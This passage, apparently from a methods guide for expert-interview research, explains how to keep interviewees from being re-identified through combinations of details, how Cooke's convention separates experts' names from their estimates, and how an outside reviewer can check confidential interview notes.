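The main danger is that a combination of details can identify an interviewee. Suppose that 300 engineers worked on a chip's firmware, 40 have since left and three of those now work for cloud operators. "A former firmware engineer" could be any of 40 people, but adding "now at a cloud operator" narrows the group to three. The study should report previous jobs and current employers in separate tables, and merge any group of one or two people into a larger one. It should also check whether the claim itself reveals where the interviewee worked. The model paragraph above refers to "AI chips" because an inside estimate for the H100 would point to Nvidia.

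Under Cooke's convention, a study lists its experts' names in one place and their estimates, labelled only by number, in another. This suits experts who will accept public thanks but don't want their employers to know which estimates are theirs. It works badly with a panel of three, since colleagues may guess who gave which estimate, but reasonably well with 15.

When even a general description would be risky, an outside reviewer can read the notes under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer can check how many people supported each claim, whether their jobs gave them the relevant knowledge and whether the study left out any dissent. The report should then name the reviewer and say what they saw. RAND names the two peer reviewers of its 2024 report, but doesn't say whether either saw the interview notes.
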